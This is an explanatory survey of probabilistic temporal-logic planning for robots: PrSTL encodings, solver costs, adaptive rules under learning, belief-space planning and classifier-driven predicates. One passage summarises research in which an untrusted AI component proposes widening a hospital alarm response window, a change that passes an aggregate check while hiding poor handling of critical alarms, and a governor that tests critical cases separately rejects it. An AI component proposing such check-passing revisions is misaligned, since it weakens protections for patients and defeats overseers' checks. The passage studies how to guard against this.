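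Σ and ε must also be fixed before the solver starts. If the solver also chooses ε, for instance to accept more risk at difficult moments and less at easy ones, the Gaussian quantile makes the problem nonconvex. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* replaces the quantile with convex approximations.

A similar problem arises when the plan affects the covariance, as when a robot can move to where its sensors work better. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and a square root is not convex. At a variance of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, which is more than the average of the standard deviations at 0 and 1. A plan halfway between two acceptable plans can therefore be unacceptable. Han and colleagues solve this by planning with the inverse of the covariance, which makes the same constraint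 convex.

"And" preserves convexity, because the overlap of two convex regions is convex. "Always" does too, since over a finite number of time steps it is one long "and". Sadigh and Kapoor call the formulas made only from predicates, "and" and "always" Convex PrSTL. They prove that finding the best controller for such a formula is a convex problem whenever the cost function is convex. Raman and colleagues had identified a comparable fragment of ordinary STL, for which planning reduces to a linear program under reasonable assumptions about the dynamics.

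Sadigh and Kapoor's theorem also needs such an assumption. They state it for any hybrid dynamical system, which can include nonlinear motion and on-off modes, but their proof deals only with the formula. The equations of motion are constraints too, and they are convex only if they are affine, meaning linear plus a constant. For example, a car driving at speed 1 for one second can end one unit to the left or right, depending on whether it heads due left or due right. Averaging these two plans gives a car that points straight ahead and travels at speed 1 but hasn't moved, which violates the equations of motion. The theorem therefore applies to affine dynamics, or to a linear approximation of the real dynamics.

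### Adding choices with 0/1 variables

The other operators involve a choice, which makes the set of satisfying plans non-convex. For example, a robot may pass a box on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the box. "Eventually" is an "or" over time steps, and "until" combines "or" with "always". For these operators, the solver needs extra binary (0 or 1) variables, each indicating whether the plan relies on a given predicate at a given time step.

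A small formula shows how this works. Over three time steps, a drone must always keep clear of a wall and must at some point get past the wall's far end, whose position is also uncertain:

G[1,3] (clear of the wall) ∧ F[1,3] (past the end)

Let h_t be the left side of line 6 for the first predicate at step t, and k_t the same for the second. Both are negative when their predicates hold. With a large constant M, the constraints are:

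- h_t < 0 for t = 1, 2 and 3
- k_t ≤ M(1 − p_t) for t = 1, 2 and 3
- p_1 + p_2 + p_3 ≥ 1, with each p_t equal to 0 or 1

If p_2 is 1, the second line becomes k_2 ≤ 0, so the drone must be past the end at step 2. (Solvers work with "at most" rather than "less than", but adding a tiny constant restores the strict inequality.) If p_2 is 0, the line only requires k_2 to be at most M, which holds anyway if M is large enough. The third line requires the drone to satisfy the predicate at one or more steps. The "always" part needs no 0/1 variables, and Sadigh and Kapoor likewise add them only for the non-convex parts of a formula.

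Raman and colleagues also use this device, called the big-M method, to encode ordinary STL, but their variable equals 1 if and only if the predicate holds, so setting it to 0 forces the predicate to be false. In PrSTL, p_t = 1 guarantees that the predicate holds, but the predicate can be true or false when p_t = 0. An if-and-only-if link would require the state to lie outside the cone whenever p_t was 0, and the outside of a cone isn't convex. Sadigh and Kapoor also give every subformula a second variable, q_t, which guarantees the negation when it equals 1. They need both variables because a PrSTL predicate and its negation can both be false.

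Solvers handle the 0/1 variables by branch and bound. The solver first lets each variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex and gives a solution at least as good as any real plan. It then fixes one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and solves each branch the same way. It can discard any branch whose relaxed solution is worse than a plan it already has. Tumova and colleagues note that this finds the global optimum in reasonable time if the dynamics and predicates are linear or convex, although the number of 0/1 variables grows with the complexity of the formula, the length of the trajectory and the fineness of the time steps.

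The choice of M affects how quickly the solver finds a plan. With M = 100 metres, the solver can begin by setting all three variables in the example to one third. The constraints then allow the drone to stay 66 metres short of the wall's end at every step, so this first solution gives almost no guidance on how to get there. With M = 10, the drone can stay only 6.7 metres short, which is a better starting point, but too small an M would rule out legitimate plans.

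### The control loop

Sadigh and Kapoor put these constraints inside a receding-horizon controller. After a short initial run to create a history, the controller repeats the following steps:

1. Replace the robot's equations of motion with a linear approximation around its current state.
2. Update the distribution of each α from the latest sensor readings, and put the new μ and Σ into the formula.
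3. Convert the formula into cone constraints and, where it contains choices, 0/1 variables.
4. Add the linear dynamics and the states already visited within the last horizon.
5. Solve for the next H inputs, and apply only the first.
6. Add the new state to the history and drop the oldest one if the history is now longer than the horizon.

The history matters for rules that span several plans, such as a requirement that the robot keep moving back and forth. The method in the 2015 preprint kept the entire history, so each problem was larger than the last. Dropping the oldest state keeps the size constant.

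The linear approximation in the first step makes the convexity theorem usable, but it can be inaccurate. For a car heading straight ahead at speed 1, the approximation treats sideways speed as equal to the heading angle in radians and forward speed as unaffected by the angle. After a 90-degree turn, it gives a forward speed of 1 and a sideways speed of 1.57, but the true values are 0 and 1. The controller recomputes the approximation at every time step, so the error affects the later part of each plan more than the next move. But the controller uses that later part to determine whether the car has time to turn before another car arrives.

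The full problem is NP-hard. Its size grows only linearly with the number of predicates and operators, but in the worst case the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0/1 variables. For Convex PrSTL, Sadigh and Kapoor say the solving time grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so a problem with twice as many constraints takes about eight times as long. Their figure is for semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation into which they translate the cone constraints.

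### Two simulated cases

Sadigh and Kapoor tested the method only in simulation. In one test, a quadrotor had to fly from the ground to a point 0.9 metres up without flying high on a low battery. At every moment, if the quadrotor was going to rise above 0.1 metres within the next 0.3 seconds, the logarithm of its battery level had to be above a minimum with probability at least 0.8 (ε = 0.2). The uncertainty about the battery was Gaussian with variance tσ², so its standard deviation grew with the square root of time. "If high, then enough battery" is equivalent to "not high, or enough battery", so encoding the rule requires 0/1 variables.

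With σ = 0, the battery level was certain and the quadrotor climbed towards its goal. With σ = 10, the quadrotor stayed below 0.1 metres whenever its confidence in the battery was low. The controller behaved as intended, but σ = 10 is an extreme value. Since Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, the margin after one second is 8.4 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, the quadrotor would need about 4,500 times the minimum charge before it could fly high. It was also safe only because it stayed too low to reach its goal at 0.9 metres. A σ of 0.1, which requires about 9 per cent more charge than the minimum after one second, would have better tested whether the controller can balance risk against the task.

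In the other test, where a car turns right at a red light, the rule requires a minimum distance of 0.4 from the approaching car. At each moment, at least one of four conditions must hold with probability 0.8: the turning car is far enough ahead of the other car, behind it, to its left or to its right. The controller plans two seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. Choosing one of four sides at each step gives about a trillion combinations, so branch and bound has to discard most of them without checking them individually.

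The other car's speed has a standard deviation of 0.4. A car whose speed is uncertain by that amount has a position uncertain by 0.4t after t seconds, so the required distance along its path is 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.4 × t:

| Time ahead | Speed known exactly | σ = 0.4, ε = 0.2 | σ = 0.4, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 s | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 2 s | 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.72 |

Two seconds ahead, the forbidden zone in front of and behind the other car is 2.7 times as long as it would be if that car's speed were known. The distance across the road stays at 0.4, because the model treats the other car's heading as known. With σ = 0.4, the longer zone closes the gap the turning car would otherwise have used, so the turning car waits. The stricter ε in the last column, which was not part of the experiment, makes the zone even longer.

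The margin here grows in proportion to time, rather than to its square root as in the battery rule, because the error in the other car's speed persists for the whole plan, like an error in a wall's position.

### How long it takes

Each optimisation in these tests took less than two seconds on a 2.3 GHz laptop-class processor. That was acceptable in simulation, which can pause until the solver finishes. But the right-turn controller was meant to act every 0.1 seconds, so on a real car a solve of nearly two seconds would take about twenty times the available time.

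Within a year of the original work, Dey and colleagues addressed the solving time by taking most of the choices away from the optimiser. Their planner builds a rapidly exploring random tree, a standard robotics tool. It picks random points, discards any inside a known obstacle, and tries to connect each remaining point to the nearest part of the tree. For each connection it solves a small PrSTL problem, and it rejects the point if no sufficiently safe path exists. These small problems contain only convex constraints because the tree handles the known obstacles. The robot follows the shortest route through the tree for a few steps, then updates its beliefs and builds a new tree.

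They compared the two methods on a simulated car driving a quarter of the way round a circular road with triangular obstacles. The original method had to treat the inner edge of the road as a 20-sided polygon, which requires an "or" with 20 alternatives. With all obstacles known in advance, the original method took 20.99 seconds and the tree method took 1.42. When the car had to learn where some obstacles were as it drove, the times were 16.98 and 2.13 seconds.

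The second comparison used ε = 0.5, which Dey and colleagues chose because it made fitting a straight boundary to triangular obstacles easier. None of the paths hit an obstacle. But at ε = 0.5 the margin is zero, so the planner used the classifier's mean boundary and ignored its uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows a speed-up for a planner that uses learned obstacles, but it didn't test the cone constraint that makes PrSTL cautious. The tree also replaces only part of the logic, because it can find a way to a goal but has no built-in way to meet a deadline or enforce a timed "until".

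Exact planning is still slow on current solvers. In *Domain-Aware Machine Learning for Accelerating MILP-Based Motion Planning with Temporal Logic*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025) timed planning for a robot that had to visit two regions within set time windows and avoid an obstacle. They represented uncertainty with 20 sampled disturbances and required most of the sampled runs to satisfy the whole formula. Each sample needs its own 0/1 variable and its own copy of the formula, so the problem had 2,320 such variables over only 15 time steps. Han and colleagues, who use Gaussian cones, reported two simulated tasks.

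| Task | Time steps | First valid plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, default solver | 15 | not given | 228.3 s (mean of 100 problems) |
| Cai and colleagues, learned guidance | 15 | not given | 195.5 s (mean of 100 problems) |
| Han and colleagues, two obstacles and a choice of goals | 15 | 2.1 s | 83.0 s |
| Han and colleagues, moving cautiously until well localised | 35 | 1.9 s | 5.6 s |

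The number of steps is a bad guide to difficulty, since Han and colleagues' longer task took less time to plan. That task has no obstacles to pass on one side or the other. Their results also suggest that a robot could act on the first valid plan, which arrived in about two seconds, without finishing the search for the best one. The first plan already satisfies every constraint, and further search might improve only its cost and safety margin.

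Sampling also limits how small a violation probability Δ can be set for the whole run. With 20 samples, the rule that Cai and colleagues use can't express a Δ below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. A smaller Δ needs more samples and therefore more 0/1 variables. But samples can come from any distribution, whereas the cone needs a Gaussian.

The learned guidance in the table is a neural network that suggests which 0/1 variables the solver should fix first. A wrong suggestion wastes time but can't make an unsafe plan pass, because the solver still checks every constraint. The 14 per cent saving leaves these problems far from real time. A related method, which chooses solver settings, was more useful on problems that the solver could not finish within 15 minutes. On the chance-constrained task, it cut the average gap in cost between the plan found so far and a reference plan from 43 to 2 per cent.

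Another option is to give up the 0/1 variables and the guarantee of finding the best plan. In *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that mixed-integer encodings can't handle nonlinear dynamics or nonlinear predicates directly. They compute how far noise could push the robot from its planned path, enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goals by that distance, and then search for a path with an ordinary nonlinear solver. Such a solver can return a mediocre plan or miss a valid one. In Han and colleagues' cautious-motion task, a nonlinear solver of this general kind ran for 204 seconds, with eight different starting guesses, and found no valid plan.

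When the approach finds a plan, it works on real machines. A four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 of Ma and colleagues' hardware trials. In simulation, with Δ set at 0.001, each of four systems satisfied its specifications in all 10,000 runs. A controller that repeatedly replanned from the latest state, but used ordinary STL rules with no allowance for noise, satisfied them in only 9 to 78 per cent of runs on the same systems.

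## Why do the rules change as data arrive, and can the robot plan for it?

A PrSTL controller gives α a new distribution every time it plans, so the set of positions that the rule allows keeps changing. Sadigh and Kapoor call their predicates adaptive for this reason. The inequality, the temporal operators with their time intervals, and ε stay as the designer wrote them. If the rule is "Stay more than a metre from the wall with probability above 0.95", that requirement stays the same throughout the flight, but the estimate of where the wall is changes, and so does the line that the drone may not cross.

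PrSTL doesn't enforce this division. Its definition allows ε to vary over time, and the published control loop lets the controller update any other changing parameter along with α. To prevent the learner from changing ε, an engineer has to set its values before the flight and lock them.

### How a reading can tighten a rule

Suppose a drone hovers beside a wall in a steady wind of unknown speed w, which is positive when it blows towards the wall. Each metre per second of wind carries the drone 0.2 metres closer to the wall before the controller can correct for it. Before take-off, the drone's model treats w as Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. A sensor then measures w with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 metre per second, which affects the reading but not the drone's motion.

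If the current distribution of w has mean m and standard deviation s, the 95 per cent rule adds a margin of 0.2 × (m + 1.645s) metres to the one metre that the drone must keep. Before any reading, the margin is 0.2 × 1.645 × 2, or 0.66 metres. A reading y changes both numbers:

1. The variance becomes 1/(1/4 + 1) = 0.8, so s falls to 0.89 whatever the sensor reads.
2. The mean becomes 0.8y, because Bayes' rule gives the reading a weight of 0.8 and the old mean, 0, a weight of 0.2.

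| Data so far | Mean of w | Standard deviation of w | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 0.66 m |
| One reading of 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 0.29 m |
| One reading of 3 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 0.89 m/s | 0.77 m |

The reading of 3 makes the drone's estimate of the wind more certain, but the drone has to keep farther from the wall because the wind is probably strong. A reading above 2.27 metres per second tightens the rule, and a lower one loosens it. Before the sensor is switched on, the model predicts a reading with mean 0 and variance 4 + 1 = 5, which gives a 15 per cent chance of a reading above 2.27. The first reading will therefore probably loosen the rule, but an engineer can't rely on that.

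Wind is a motivating example in both the 2016 paper and Sadigh and Kapoor's preprint, but neither version includes an experiment with it. Of the simulated cases, only a flight under an unknown ceiling involves learning. The uncertainty about the battery grows on a fixed schedule, and the standard deviation of the other car's speed stays at its preset value no matter how long the robot watches the car.

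### The plan that went through the ceiling

In the ceiling case, a simulated quadrotor takes off from the origin, flies to a point one unit away along each horizontal axis, and lands. It isn't given the exact position of the ceiling above its route. It senses a grid of points around its body and labels each as free or blocked. A Bayesian classifier learns from these labels, and the quadrotor must stay in the region that the classifier marks as free, with ε at 0.05. The controller plans 0.6 seconds ahead, in 20 steps of 0.03 seconds.

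The quadrotor's first planned path went through the ceiling because the classifier had placed the ceiling too high. Sadigh and Kapoor say that the quadrotor would have collided if it had kept to that first estimate. Each new set of labels moved the estimated boundary, though, and the controller changed the path, so the quadrotor reached its goal safely.

So a plan with a stated probability above 0.95 at the first step would still have ended in a crash. Perhaps the classifier's distribution was right and this was one of the unlucky cases that ε permits. More likely, the classifier had so few data points that its estimate came mostly from its prior, which was wrong about this ceiling. One run can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the 0.95 was a probability under the classifier's distribution after a handful of readings, and the safety of the flight depended on later updates to that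 distribution.

It also required the sensors to detect the ceiling while the quadrotor still had room to turn, a condition the formula does not include. Whether they can do so depends on their range and on the quadrotor's speed and agility. A faster quadrotor with the same classifier could have satisfied the rule at every step until no safe move was left.

### When there is no allowed plan left

Suppose the drone from the wind example is in a corridor 3.4 metres wide, with the wind blowing across it, and must now keep a metre from both walls. Before any wind reading, it needs 1.66 metres on each side, which leaves a band only 8 centimetres wide in the middle. Then the sensor measures a wind of 3 metres per second towards the left wall. The drone now needs 1.77 metres on the left but only 0.81 on the right, since the wind will carry it away from the right wall.

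| Data so far | Allowed distance from the left wall | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 1.66 to 1.74 m | 0.08 m |
| One reading of 3 m/s towards the left wall | 1.77 to 2.59 m | 0.81 m |

The allowed band is now about ten times as wide, but it contains none of the positions the rule allowed before. Under the drone's own model, the first reading has a 21 per cent chance of shifting the band completely off the old one, in one direction or the other. A drone at 1.70 metres has to move 7 centimetres. If it can't do so before the rule next applies, no sequence of inputs satisfies the formula and the solver returns nothing, a case the published algorithm has no step for.

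The solver can also fail to find a solution for a second reason. Each new problem also contains the states of the previous horizon, and Sadigh and Kapoor don't specify whether the old or the new distribution applies to them. If the new one does, a drone that hovered at 1.70 metres when that was allowed has retroactively broken an "always" rule, and no later action can satisfy it.

A robot can also lose its last allowed plan without learning anything new. Rules often extend beyond the planning horizon, and Sadigh and Kapoor "act optimistically" about that later period by treating an "always" rule as satisfied there. Suppose a drone must always stay short of a wall. It flies towards the wall at 4 metres per second, can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, and plans 0.6 seconds ahead. It needs 4 metres to stop, but it travels only 2.04 metres during 0.6 seconds of full braking, so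 the controller can still find an allowed plan when the wall is just over 2 metres away. At the end of that plan, the drone is still moving at 2.8 metres per second and can't stop before the wall.

The same optimism lets the robot keep postponing a task. In the published constraints, an "eventually" rule has no effect until its whole time window fits inside the horizon. A drone with 20 seconds to reach a landing pad and a horizon of 0.6 seconds could idle for more than 19 seconds without violating any constraint. In the ceiling case, the quadrotor kept moving because the objective function penalised distance from the goal.

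Control engineers usually handle the first problem by requiring every plan to end in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as hovering at an allowed distance. A related tool in the survey by Tumova and colleagues, the control barrier function, keeps the robot inside a set it can always remain in. With a fixed rule and a correct model of the motion, this guarantees there will be another plan. The guarantee no longer holds when the rule is adaptive, because the next reading can move the boundary past a drone that is hovering still.

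Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the robot does when no plan qualifies. Tumova and colleagues list several responses from earlier work, including revising the specification until the robot can meet it and looking for the behaviour that violates it least. The second is plainly better for the drone in the corridor, because the rule should stay as it is and the drone should head for the new band as fast as it can.

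### How often does a good plan go bad?

If the drone commits to a plan and will carry it out whatever it learns, probability theory limits how often this can happen. Let p be the probability, given the data so far, that the plan breaks the rule. Each reading moves p up or down. If the model is correct, the average of the possible new values of p, weighted by the probability of each reading, equals the current p. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

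In the wind example, a drone that commits to hovering 1.66 metres from the wall breaks the rule if w is above 3.29 metres per second. At the start, p is 0.05. A reading of 3 raises it to 0.16, and a reading of 0 lowers it to about 0.0001. The average of p over all possible readings is still 0.05.

How likely is p ever to reach 0.5, where the plan is as likely to fail as to succeed? The answer takes three steps:

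1. Let c be the probability that p reaches 0.5 at some point. Imagine an observer who stops watching at that moment, or who watches to the end if it never comes.
2. Choosing when to stop doesn't change the average, so the last value of p that the observer sees still averages 0.05.
3. With probability c that last value is at least 0.5, and otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore 0.05 ≥ 0.5c, and c is at most 0.1.

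The bound holds however many readings arrive, and it is fairly tight here. With unlimited readings the drone would learn w exactly, and p would end at 1 in the 5 per cent of cases where the plan is bad. The probability that p passes 0.5 at some point is therefore between 5 and 10 per cent.

By the same argument, a plan that starts with risk p has at most a p/ε chance of ever reaching the limit ε. This bound is no help for a plan that starts at the limit, because the ratio is 1. But if a drone's plan starts with p = 0.01, it has at least an 80 per cent chance of always staying within ε = 0.05. Starting at that lower risk requires a margin of 0.93 metres instead of 0.66, so an extra 27 centimetres gives the drone considerable protection against running out of allowed plans.

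A real controller, though, changes its plan as readings arrive. After a reading of 0, the required margin drops to 0.29 metres, and a controller whose goal is to be near the wall will move closer until p is back at 0.05. Every such move adds risk, and the bound of 0.1 covers only the original plan. The bound also fails when the prior is wrong. If the real standard deviation of the wind were 4 metres per second instead of 2, the first reading alone would push p past 0.5 with probability 0.16.

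### Can a rule be a specification if a learner can loosen it?

Engineers write a specification so that they can check a system against it. If the system's own classifier can make the rule easier to satisfy, the rule may no longer count as a specification.

The reply is that the classifier changes an estimate, not the requirement. If new data show that a wall is farther away than a drone had estimated, the drone may fly closer to the wall's old estimated position, but it must still stay one metre from the wall. The martingale property supports this reply in one respect. If a learner's model is correct, it can't make a plan look safer on average by choosing which sensor to use, because the average of p is the same for every sensor.

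However, this depends entirely on the model. An overconfident classifier shrinks the margin just as effectively as rewriting the rule would, and an observer who saw only the drone's path couldn't tell which had happened. Besides locking ε, engineers therefore need to check the model's estimates in the situations where errors matter most, which is the harder task.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, studies the more drastic case in which an AI component proposes changes to the requirement itself. The rules have the form "whenever A happens, B must follow within a given time, with at least a given probability". In a hospital, A could be an alarm for low blood oxygen and B a documented intervention. Lanotte treats the AI component as untrusted and leaves the decision to a separate program, the governor, which works within limits that the designer sets beforehand:

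- No revision can remove the protected triggers, such as the alarms that a clinical protocol classes as critical, or the protected part of the response.
- Probability thresholds and time windows must come from a set that never changes.
- A revision applies only to later events. The governor judges an alarm by the version of the rule that was in force when the alarm went off.

The title refers to failures that these limits miss. In a synthetic trace of 30,000 alarms, about a tenth were critical. The AI component proposed extending the response window from 1–3 time units to 1–8. Under the longer window, staff responded in time to 95.3 per cent of all alarms, above the required 90 per cent, but to only 60.8 per cent of the critical ones. A test on the overall rate accepted the change after 3,321 alarms. Lanotte's governor also tests the critical alarms separately, and it never accepted the change.

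Separate testing is slow when critical cases are rare. With a threshold of 90 per cent and the error allowance in Lanotte's example, the governor needs 928 critical alarms even if staff respond to every one. If one alarm in a hundred is critical, it needs about 92,800 alarms in total. The certificate also covers only the responses already counted. Whether later responses will be as good depends on conditions staying the same.

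Lanotte's experiments involve streams of events rather than robots, but the same failure can occur in PrSTL even if the requirement doesn't change. A classifier that labels 95 per cent of all points correctly may mislabel most of the points within a few centimetres of a wall, and those points determine whether the drone crashes. The third limit also settles the question about the drone's past states. If each state is judged against the distribution the controller had at the time, a new reading can't turn a compliant flight into a violation.

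### Planning to learn

The PrSTL controller reacts to new data but doesn't plan for data it could collect later. Each plan uses the current distribution of α over the whole horizon and assumes no further measurements, so it doesn't account for the benefit of moving to get a better view of a wall. If a gap is too narrow for the robot's present uncertainty, the robot may wait in front of it indefinitely, even if a short detour would give it a clear view.

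To plan the detour, the robot has to predict how its own belief will change. In the wind example, it can predict that one reading will reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 0.89, whatever the sensor reads, but not where the mean will go. For a robot with linear motion and Gaussian noise, the same is true of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a Gaussian belief. The covariance depends on where the robot goes and which sensors it uses, while the mean also depends on what the sensors will read.

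*Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016) presents Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic (GDTL), in which each predicate is an inequality on the mean and covariance of the robot's belief about its own state. One example task requires the robot to reach region A and the variance of its state estimate to fall below 0.1 m². The robot always knows its own belief, so it always knows whether such a predicate is true. Negation therefore works as it does in ordinary STL, without PrSTL's undecided cases. However, GDTL's temporal operators have no time intervals, so it can specify the order of events but not a deadline in seconds.

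Their planner works in four steps:

1. It picks random points in the robot's workspace and computes a feedback controller for each, which steers the robot to the point and holds it there.
2. While the robot stays near a point, its covariance settles at a value that the planner can calculate. The planner can then ignore how the robot got there, which removes most of the cost of planning with beliefs.
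3. It simulates trips between neighbouring points to estimate how each trip is likely to affect progress on the formula.
4. It chooses the next point at every stage so as to maximise the estimated probability of satisfying the whole formula.

This probability refers to the robot's belief. If its estimate is off, a robot can satisfy "the estimated position is in region A and the variance is below 0.1" while standing outside region A. A designer who cares about the real position has to account for this error when choosing the variance limit.

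GDTL has run on real machines. Vasile and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot, using a network of fixed cameras that located the robot with some noise. Leahy, Cristofalo and colleagues (2019), in *Control in belief space with temporal logic specifications using vision-based localization*, replaced the fixed cameras with flying ones. Two quadrotors first built a map, and then a quadrotor with a camera tracked a ground robot during its mission. Leahy and colleagues report ten successful trials. Even if no other trials failed, ten trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so they show that the system works but give little evidence of how reliably.

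A rule about beliefs doesn't have to involve learning. *Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion* (2024) extends GDTL to real-valued signals, but its beliefs don't depend on past observations. The calculated risk therefore stays the same however much the robot observes.

Han and colleagues return to beliefs that improve with observation, and add deadlines and a guarantee of finding the best plan. Their planner works with precision, the inverse of the covariance, so each measurement simply adds to the total. In the wind example, the prior variance of 4 is a precision of 0.25. The reading adds 1, and the total of 1.25 gives the variance of 0.8.

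Between measurements, random disturbances reduce the precision according to a nonlinear equation, which would make the problem nonconvex if it were imposed exactly. Han and colleagues replace it with an inequality that lets the planner assume any precision up to the true value. The set of plans that satisfy the inequality is convex, apart from the 0/1 variables for choices. Assuming less precision only makes the planner's task harder, so any plan that passes with a lower value also passes with the true one. They prove that the two versions of the problem have the same valid plans and the same best plan.

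The proof requires the sensor's information to be a concave function of position (one that curves downwards, like a dome) or the highest of several such functions, in which case extra 0/1 variables select among them. A room with a few lamps fits this requirement, and both simulated tests use a robot that locates itself well in the light and badly in the dark.

In the first test, the robot had 15 steps to reach one of two goals. Given its initial uncertainty, no direct path through the narrow gap between two obstacles satisfied the risk limit. Without being told to explore, the robot went to a lamp first to locate itself, then passed through the gap. It then chose a smaller, more distant goal beside the second lamp over the nearer one, because the objective rewarded robustness much more than it penalised effort. The plan's robustness was 0.146, compared with 0.129 for the best plan that a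 general nonlinear solver found in about twice the time.

In the second test, the robot had to stay in its starting region until its total variance was below 0.05, and to move slowly while the variance was above that limit. It moved slowly towards the brighter end of the region for 12 steps, met the variance limit at step 13, and then sped up towards its goal. The plan's robustness was only 0.0047. This number is hard to interpret because it is computed from margins in variance, speed and distance, but it leaves the robot very little room for error.

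Han and colleagues also assume that every future measurement will equal its predicted value, so the plan doesn't allow for measurements that turn out worse than predicted. Da Silva, Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications*, make the same assumption because the observations are unknown at planning time. The assumption keeps the problem manageable because it fixes the path of the mean and leaves only the covariance to plan for.

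In the wind example, the predicted reading is 0, so a planner of this kind would count on a margin of 0.29 metres after the first measurement. Half of all readings are above 0 and require a larger margin. If the drone hovered at the planned distance whatever the sensor read, it would break the rule 23 per cent of the time, although the plan was meant to limit this to 5 per cent. The robot therefore still has to replan after each measurement, and there may be no allowed plan left. Han and colleagues evaluate their plans under the same assumption about measurements, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

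Their tests also cover only the robot's uncertainty about its own position. To plan a better look at a wall, an engineer could add the wall's position to the state, so that the belief covers both. The proofs require some random motion in every state variable, so the model would have to let the wall drift slightly. The engineer would also need to know how much a camera reveals about the wall from each position. For a learned classifier, this is much harder to write down than the brightness of a lamp.

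## How do the outputs of cameras and classifiers enter a rule?

In PrSTL, the easiest perception model to put into a rule is a Bayesian linear classifier, like the one that learned the ceiling in Sadigh and Kapoor's simulated flight. It computes a weighted sum of a point's coordinates, and a negative sum means the point is free. If the uncertain weights are Gaussian, their mean and covariance can be used directly in the cone constraint.

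A modern object detector is a neural network that takes a whole camera image or lidar scan (a cloud of laser range measurements) and returns a list of objects, each with a class label such as "pedestrian", a box around the object and a confidence score between 0 and 1. None of these is a Gaussian weight. The label is discrete, and a camera's boxes are in pixels while the rule is in metres. Missed objects are a bigger problem because they aren't on the list. PrSTL keeps a drone farther from a wall whose position is uncertain, but it adds no margin around a pedestrian the detector missed.

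### From a score to a probability

A detector's score can differ widely from the probability that the rule needs. *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses detector scores to search videos for events. In its running example, a pedestrian score of 0.15 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance that a pedestrian is there, while for cars the matching score is 0.5. These values come from checking how often the object was present at each score in held-out images with known contents. This is a form of calibration, and it can fail when conditions change.

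Even exact error rates don't give the probability that an object is there, because that also depends on how common the object is. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 90 per cent of the frames that contain one and in 5 per cent of those that don't, and that 1 per cent of frames contain a pedestrian. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reported pedestrian is real:

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.15

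Out of 10,000 frames, 100 contain a pedestrian and the detector reports 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 frames, so most reports are wrong. Outside a school, where 30 per cent of frames might contain a pedestrian, the same detector's reports are far more reliable:

| Share of frames with a pedestrian | Probability after a report | Probability after no report |
|---|---|---|
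| 1% | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.04 |

A probabilistic predicate should use these numbers. Take the rule "no pedestrian ahead" with ε at 0.05. On the quiet road, the probability that no pedestrian is ahead is 0.99 before the camera takes a picture, so the predicate is true. After a report of a pedestrian, the probability drops to 0.85 and the predicate is false, so the car has to brake for what is probably a false alarm. This is reasonable for protecting pedestrians, but a designer should know that the car will brake for about five false alarms for every real pedestrian it detects. Outside the school, with a stricter ε of 0.01, the car can't drive on even after a frame with no report, because a 4 per cent chance of a pedestrian remains.

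### From a table of errors to the probability of obeying a rule

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, take a different approach. They leave the controller as it is, let it believe every label, and calculate how often it will break its rules as a result. Their input is a confusion matrix, a standard table of a classifier's error rates. Their main example, which comes from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and runs only in simulation, uses this one:

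| Label | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| "Other object" | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| "Nothing" | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

A car drives along a road of 65 cells, with pavement beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop in cell 56; otherwise it must not stop there. It must never stop in an earlier cell. Badithela and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). Like STL, LTL has "always", "eventually" and "until", but it applies them to true-or-false statements at discrete steps and has no time limits in seconds. The rule against stopping in cell 56 when there is no pedestrian is G(pedestrian ∨ ¬(cell = 56 ∧ speed = 0)).

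The car can change its speed by one cell per step at each step. When the label is "pedestrian", the controller brakes so as to stop in cell 56. When it is "other object", the controller slows the car to speed 1, and when it is "nothing", the car accelerates to its maximum speed. The probability of obeying the rules then comes from four steps:

1. Choose what is really on the pavement, which selects one column of the table.
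2. For every combination of cell and speed, and for every label, work out the car's next cell and speed.
3. Give that transition the label's probability. If two labels lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.
4. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the total probability of the paths that satisfy the formula.

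One case is simple enough to check by hand. With a pedestrian present, a car that starts at speed 10 can only just stop in time, so it has to slow down at each of ten steps. At each of the first nine, the label "pedestrian" or "other object" is enough to slow the car, and the probability of getting one of the two is 12/15. At the last step the label must be "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15. The car therefore stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895. The paper mistakenly prints this as 0.895, which would mean that the car usually succeeds when it usually fails.

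By the same reasoning, a car with a top speed of 1 depends only on the last label and stops correctly with probability 0.67. With the same classifier and rule, the slower car is more than seven times as likely to obey the rule, so you can't tell whether a robot is safe from its classifier's accuracy alone.

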